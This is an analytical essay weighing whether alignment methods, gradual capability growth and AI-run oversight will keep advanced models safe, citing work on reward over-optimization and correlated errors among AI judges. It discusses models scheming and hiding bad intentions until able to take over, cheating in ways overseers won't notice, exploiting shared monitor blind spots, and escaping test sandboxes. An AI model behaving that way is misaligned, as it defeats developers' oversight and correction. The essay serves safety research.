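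Doing what people want can also be dangerous. Byrnes points out that governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite a risk of leaks that he thinks far outweighs the benefits. A model that faithfully served those governments would help with the research, however well it understood them.

### "Alignment methods work better on smarter models"

Even if understanding isn't enough, developers' training methods may keep working as capability grows. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope (2023) listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as a better balance between model size and training data. Pope expected none of the 88 pairs to interfere catastrophically, even though the researchers behind the advances had not been trying to keep them compatible with alignment techniques. For instance,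 letting a model look up documents might upset the settings for its feedback training, but ordinary engineering could fix that.

Pope made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, such as some kinds of interpretability, because a new type of network may need new tools. He also thought it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data repeatedly, since models get their values mostly from data. He recommended testing the claim by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether they interfere with each other.

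Mowshowitz disputed this in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). In the discussion below it, Pope described the interference so far as small and manageable. Another participant went further, arguing that more capable systems are generally easier to work with and that old techniques usually work better on them. Mowshowitz expected large enough advances to break every known technique.

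Many of the eleven advances on Pope's list make training cheaper or more stable, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits. A model trained this way is no harder for people to supervise than an equally able model trained the old way. The list is therefore good evidence that alignment methods still run on new kinds of models, but weak evidence for the broader claim people often draw from it, that these methods work on models more able than the people giving the feedback. Mowshowitz's claim about every known technique is equally untested.

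#### Over-optimizing a reward

A participant in the same discussion gave a more specific reason for doubt. To train a model on human feedback, developers usually build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the original model to get high scores from it. These scores only approximate what people want, so past a certain point, more training raises the scores while the answers get worse.

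In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect for a method that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true quality of the answers roughly followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is how far the method has moved the answers from what the model would otherwise have produced, and α and β are constants. Training follows a slightly different curve that also rises and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. A weak model that reaches d = 4 in a week of training ends up with a quality of 2.4. If a more capable model reaches d = 8 in the same week, it ends up with 1.6, so the same method has produced a worse result.

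The participant also suggested stopping the training earlier for more capable models, so that both models in the example could reach 2.5. Over-optimization is therefore a good objection to reusing a method unchanged, but a weak one to adjusting it. It is also unclear how often more capable models overshoot, since the earlier research Canale reviewed had mixed results.

The remedy works only if someone can tell when the answers start to get worse. People can do this for a cover letter, but may not be able to for a long proof or a plan for reorganizing a power grid. Their ability to judge the results weakens relative to the model's capability, and the claim that alignment methods improve with capability doesn't account for this.

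#### Which generalizes further

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point when an AI's abilities start to work in situations far from its training, but its alignment does not carry over to them. People who expect this often cite human evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception.

Pope had two objections to this comparison. The first was that human abilities took off because culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned, whereas nearly all of what earlier animals learned died with them. AI developers waste nothing on that scale, so they have no similar leap ahead. The second was that modern people grew up in the modern world, so they are more like a new training run on different data than a model trained in the ancient world and then released into this one.

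Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy and replaces it with a story. A designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. She returns to find people eating ice cream and exploring video games from their sofas. Their drives haven't changed, but they have invented options she never tested. Other writers reply that humans still have children and have not gone extinct, so Ev should be fairly pleased. Byrnes thinks this misses his point that Ev couldn't have predicted the result.

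The story applies to an AI that can come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them without human help. In January 2025 Byrnes thought that no public model did this to a significant degree, and that people were therefore wrong to extrapolate from how well those models behaved. Developers have since released much stronger models, so his premise about what public models can do needs checking again.

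Byrnes also considers how alignment could keep up. People might stay involved at every step and clarify what they want as new options appear, which is how they mostly used models when he wrote. He doubts this will last once AIs can work without people. The model's good motives might also persist, which he considers neither likely by default nor hopeless. Developers can also watch their models closely, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years.

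Capabilities do have one advantage over alignment, because a model can usually correct its factual mistakes more easily than flaws in its values. A model that is wrong about how a piece of code works gets an error message and can correct itself. If it has come to value praise slightly more than its developers intended, it gets no such message and by its own standards nothing is wrong, so someone else has to notice the fault and fix it. Capability alone won't repair a misdirected motive, but alignment can still generalize well if training attached the motive to the right thing.

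There is decent evidence that today's methods, with some adjustment, will work on the next ordinary model. The claim that they will keep working better as models get smarter has much less support, because it depends on people continuing to recognize good results.

### "Capability grows in small steps, so failures will show before they are serious"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Some critics replied that AI won't go from harmless to unstoppable in one decisive moment, because companies release a long series of models, each a bit more capable and more widely used than the last. They expect any growing tendency to deceive people to grow gradually too, so people will see it in the real world well before any model could kill everyone.

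Google DeepMind relies on a similar idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general capability won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods as they go and discover which assumptions were wrong. They can also prepare only for the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. Shah and colleagues accept that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they would very probably have missed some major problem.

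The assumption about capability is reasonable, but the argument needs more than that.

| Premise | Group |
|---|---|
| General capability rises in small steps | Not a safety property |
| People can see a failure when it first appears | Weakening |
| A fix for the mild failure also works on the serious one | Disputed |
| People have enough time to find the fix | Weakening, if AI speeds up research |

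#### Thresholds

A small gain in skill can make a big difference to what a model can achieve. For example, if a cyberattack has 50 stages that must all succeed, a model that gets each stage right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per stage, it completes the attack in about 8% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 61%. Developers who counted only completed attacks would see very few and then suddenly many. This kind of threshold is manageable if they measure success at each stage, because they would then see the danger coming.

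Concealment is a harder case. Suppose models can reliably hide bad intentions once they reach capability level X, but can't take over until a much higher level Y. Between X and Y, people would see no failures even if every model were scheming. If the gap were 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would last about 17 months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Researchers could study only the schemers below X, which are clumsy enough to get caught and may differ from later ones in other ways. If Y were lower than X, there would probably be failed attempts and plenty of warning.

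The critics answer that a model would need very strange motives to hide for several generations. It would have to care about almost nothing except an eventual takeover, and be content for a later model to carry it out. Others reply that patience would make sense if successive models shared goals. Nobody has good evidence on this, and the need to assume shared goals makes it seem less likely that a model would hide completely for so long. But a model can have ordinary reasons to hide things. If it expects its developer to train away any cheating that people notice, it has a reason to cheat in ways they won't notice.

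#### Small changes that add up

Relying on small steps has some mathematical support. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats an agent as safe if it shuts down soon enough, or with a high enough probability. For agents that meet certain conditions, it proves that a small enough change to their environment won't make them much less safe. In one of the two cases it covers, the paper also proves a limit on how fast safety can fall under slightly larger changes.

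However, the theorem concerns changes in an agent's surroundings, not in its capability. It also guarantees only that some change is small enough, and successive commercial releases may differ by more than that.

Small losses also accumulate. If every release keeps 98% of its predecessor's safety score, the score after 20 releases is 67% of the original. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one and accepted drops of up to 2% would approve all 20. Comparing every model with a fixed standard avoids this while the test remains valid.

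#### Steps that come faster

Shah and colleagues assume nothing about how fast AI will progress in calendar time. They think AI could plausibly automate research and so accelerate its own development. If progress became four times as fast, the 17 months in the earlier example would shrink to about four. People would see the same number of models, and perhaps the same warnings, but have a quarter of the time to respond. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI may have to take on more of the safety work in that case.

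#### Situations too dangerous to test

Even if capability grew perfectly smoothly, some model would eventually be the first with a real opportunity to take control, and developers can't safely give it that opportunity as a test. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test the model in safe situations, then rely on it to behave well in dangerous ones. With each new kind of dangerous situation, they again have to rely on behavior they haven't tested there, although success with the first kind is some evidence about the rest.

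Carlsmith gives several reasons why the leap from safe tests to dangerous situations may be manageable. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, even though the friend has never had it. Engineers landed people on the moon without being able to practice the whole mission first. The model only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and researchers can run huge numbers of safe tests, including on milder versions of the same transition. Training that accidentally rewards cheating also doesn't necessarily produce a model that would seize power.

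The comparison with a friend is less reassuring than the others. People's trust in their friends draws on long experience of other humans, including many who had the chance to kill someone and didn't, but there is no such record for highly capable AIs.

Carlsmith also thinks that safe tests will become scarcer. It may be risky just to talk to an AI that is persuasive enough, or to run one on an ordinary computer if it is skilled enough at hacking. Unless containment improves at the same rate, developers will be able to safely test less of a model's behavior as it becomes more capable.

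The argument from small steps is therefore good for failures that a model doesn't try to hide, such as recklessness. It is much weaker for concealed failures, because it depends on them staying equally visible, and they become harder to see as models get better at hiding them.

### "Stronger AI will supervise stronger AI"

AI might be able to oversee models that people can't. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so they plan to use both AI and people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. They note that more capable AI should help with monitoring in particular.

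Of the four arguments, only this one proposes an extra safeguard, and it could work. Under the formula Engels and colleagues used, an overseer that improves as fast as the model it watches turns a weakening property into a neutral one. But the overseer must also be trustworthy, and its mistakes must be reasonably independent of other overseers' mistakes and of the flaws in the model it supervises.

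Trustworthiness is a neutral property, so developers need separate evidence of it for each new overseer. An overseer with the same training as the model it watches could have the same bad motives. Shah and colleagues partly allow for this with a second line of defense, in which developers treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit what it can access. They also caution against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

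Similar concerns apply to AI that does safety research. Byrnes expects today's kind of AI tools to make researchers somewhat more productive, but thinks a tenfold gain would require AI that can do open-ended research by itself. People would need to align that AI first, so he calls the plan to use it for safety research a chicken-and-egg error. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because AI that developers have made safe at one level of capability could help them make the next level safe.

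#### Models that make the same mistakes

Adding overseers helps much less when they tend to miss the same bad actions. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1% of the time. If half of each overseer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss the same action about 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. A model that knew about the blind spot could choose only bad actions that fall within it.

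Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracy would show. In a simple version that counts only right and wrong answers, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

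Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain much of this trend.

They also found that AI judges preferred models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

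Similarity also seems to limit what one model can teach another. In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models already specialized for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to about 82.5%, surpassing the smaller models' score of about 79%. They gained more on tasks where the two models had differed more at the start. This is encouraging for supervision by weaker models, but the benefit would shrink if models became more alike.

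The study used multiple-choice questions and doesn't show that similarity caused these effects. But a later paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

#### How many overseers a panel is worth

The cost of shared errors can be expressed as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, it is

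$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%.

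Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from a standard test.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
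| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using different companies' models didn't solve the problem, because leading models from different developers were about as correlated with each other as the Gemini models were. Mixing strong and weak judges restored some independence. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest judges alone, so more independence doesn't always make up for weaker judges.

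These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. When the answer key is wrong, all the judges who give the right answer are marked wrong together. For example, if judges are truly wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of each other, and the key is wrong on another 4%, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that errors in the key made little difference for the weak judges, but such errors matter much more for judges who are rarely wrong. Kohli's questions have a similar problem, because people often disagreed about the answers.

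Forecasting avoids the problem of a wrong answer key because events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, and any surprising event will make most forecasters wrong in the same direction. The gap is still large enough that the models probably have much in common.

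So independence seems to weaken as capability grows, though less steeply than the raw figures suggest. Developers can measure shared errors on examples with trusted answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and choose their overseers accordingly. Measuring them is harder for work that nobody can check, where developers would most want AI overseers. Without such measurements, developers should treat agreement among three overseers as only slightly better evidence than the judgment of one.

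### Treating a temporary problem as permanent

Three of these arguments go wrong because they leave out a property that weakens as capability grows. People who expect alignment methods to improve with capability tend to overlook that humans become less able to judge the results. The argument from small steps leaves out models' growing ability to conceal failures, and the argument for AI overseers leaves out the growing similarity of models' mistakes. The argument from understanding instead wrongly assumes that motive, a neutral property, strengthens as understanding does.

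Pessimists can make the reverse mistake of assuming that a problem will last when more scale or better training would remove it. Someone extrapolating from the first TruthfulQA results would have wrongly expected models to keep getting less truthful. Newer Claude models also left their test sandbox much less often, though this may be partly because they recognized the tests.

Pope thinks arguments from evolution make this mistake. He compares them to worrying that your cars will explode because another company's cars, which had landmines for hubcaps, exploded. If you know why something failed and your own design lacks that cause, the failure isn't a reason to expect yours to fail. Mowshowitz replies that evolution must be some evidence, because if humans had developed slowly and still cared mainly about spreading their genes, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI. He is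 right, but the evidence is weak and gets weaker as people learn more about how AI training differs from evolution.

A pessimistic argument therefore needs a reason why the problem would persist if developers trained against it. There is often no good reason to expect this of visible faults such as flattery or careless deletions, and developers have reduced several of them. Faults that a model can hide may persist because training may remove only their signs.

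Shared mistakes among overseers could also be temporary, because nobody has identified their cause. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a common reinforcement-learning method makes models' errors more alike. They trained three small models with it, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Developers might be able to deliberately train overseers to differ, but Goel and colleagues describe making a model less similar to others without making it less capable as a challenging open problem.
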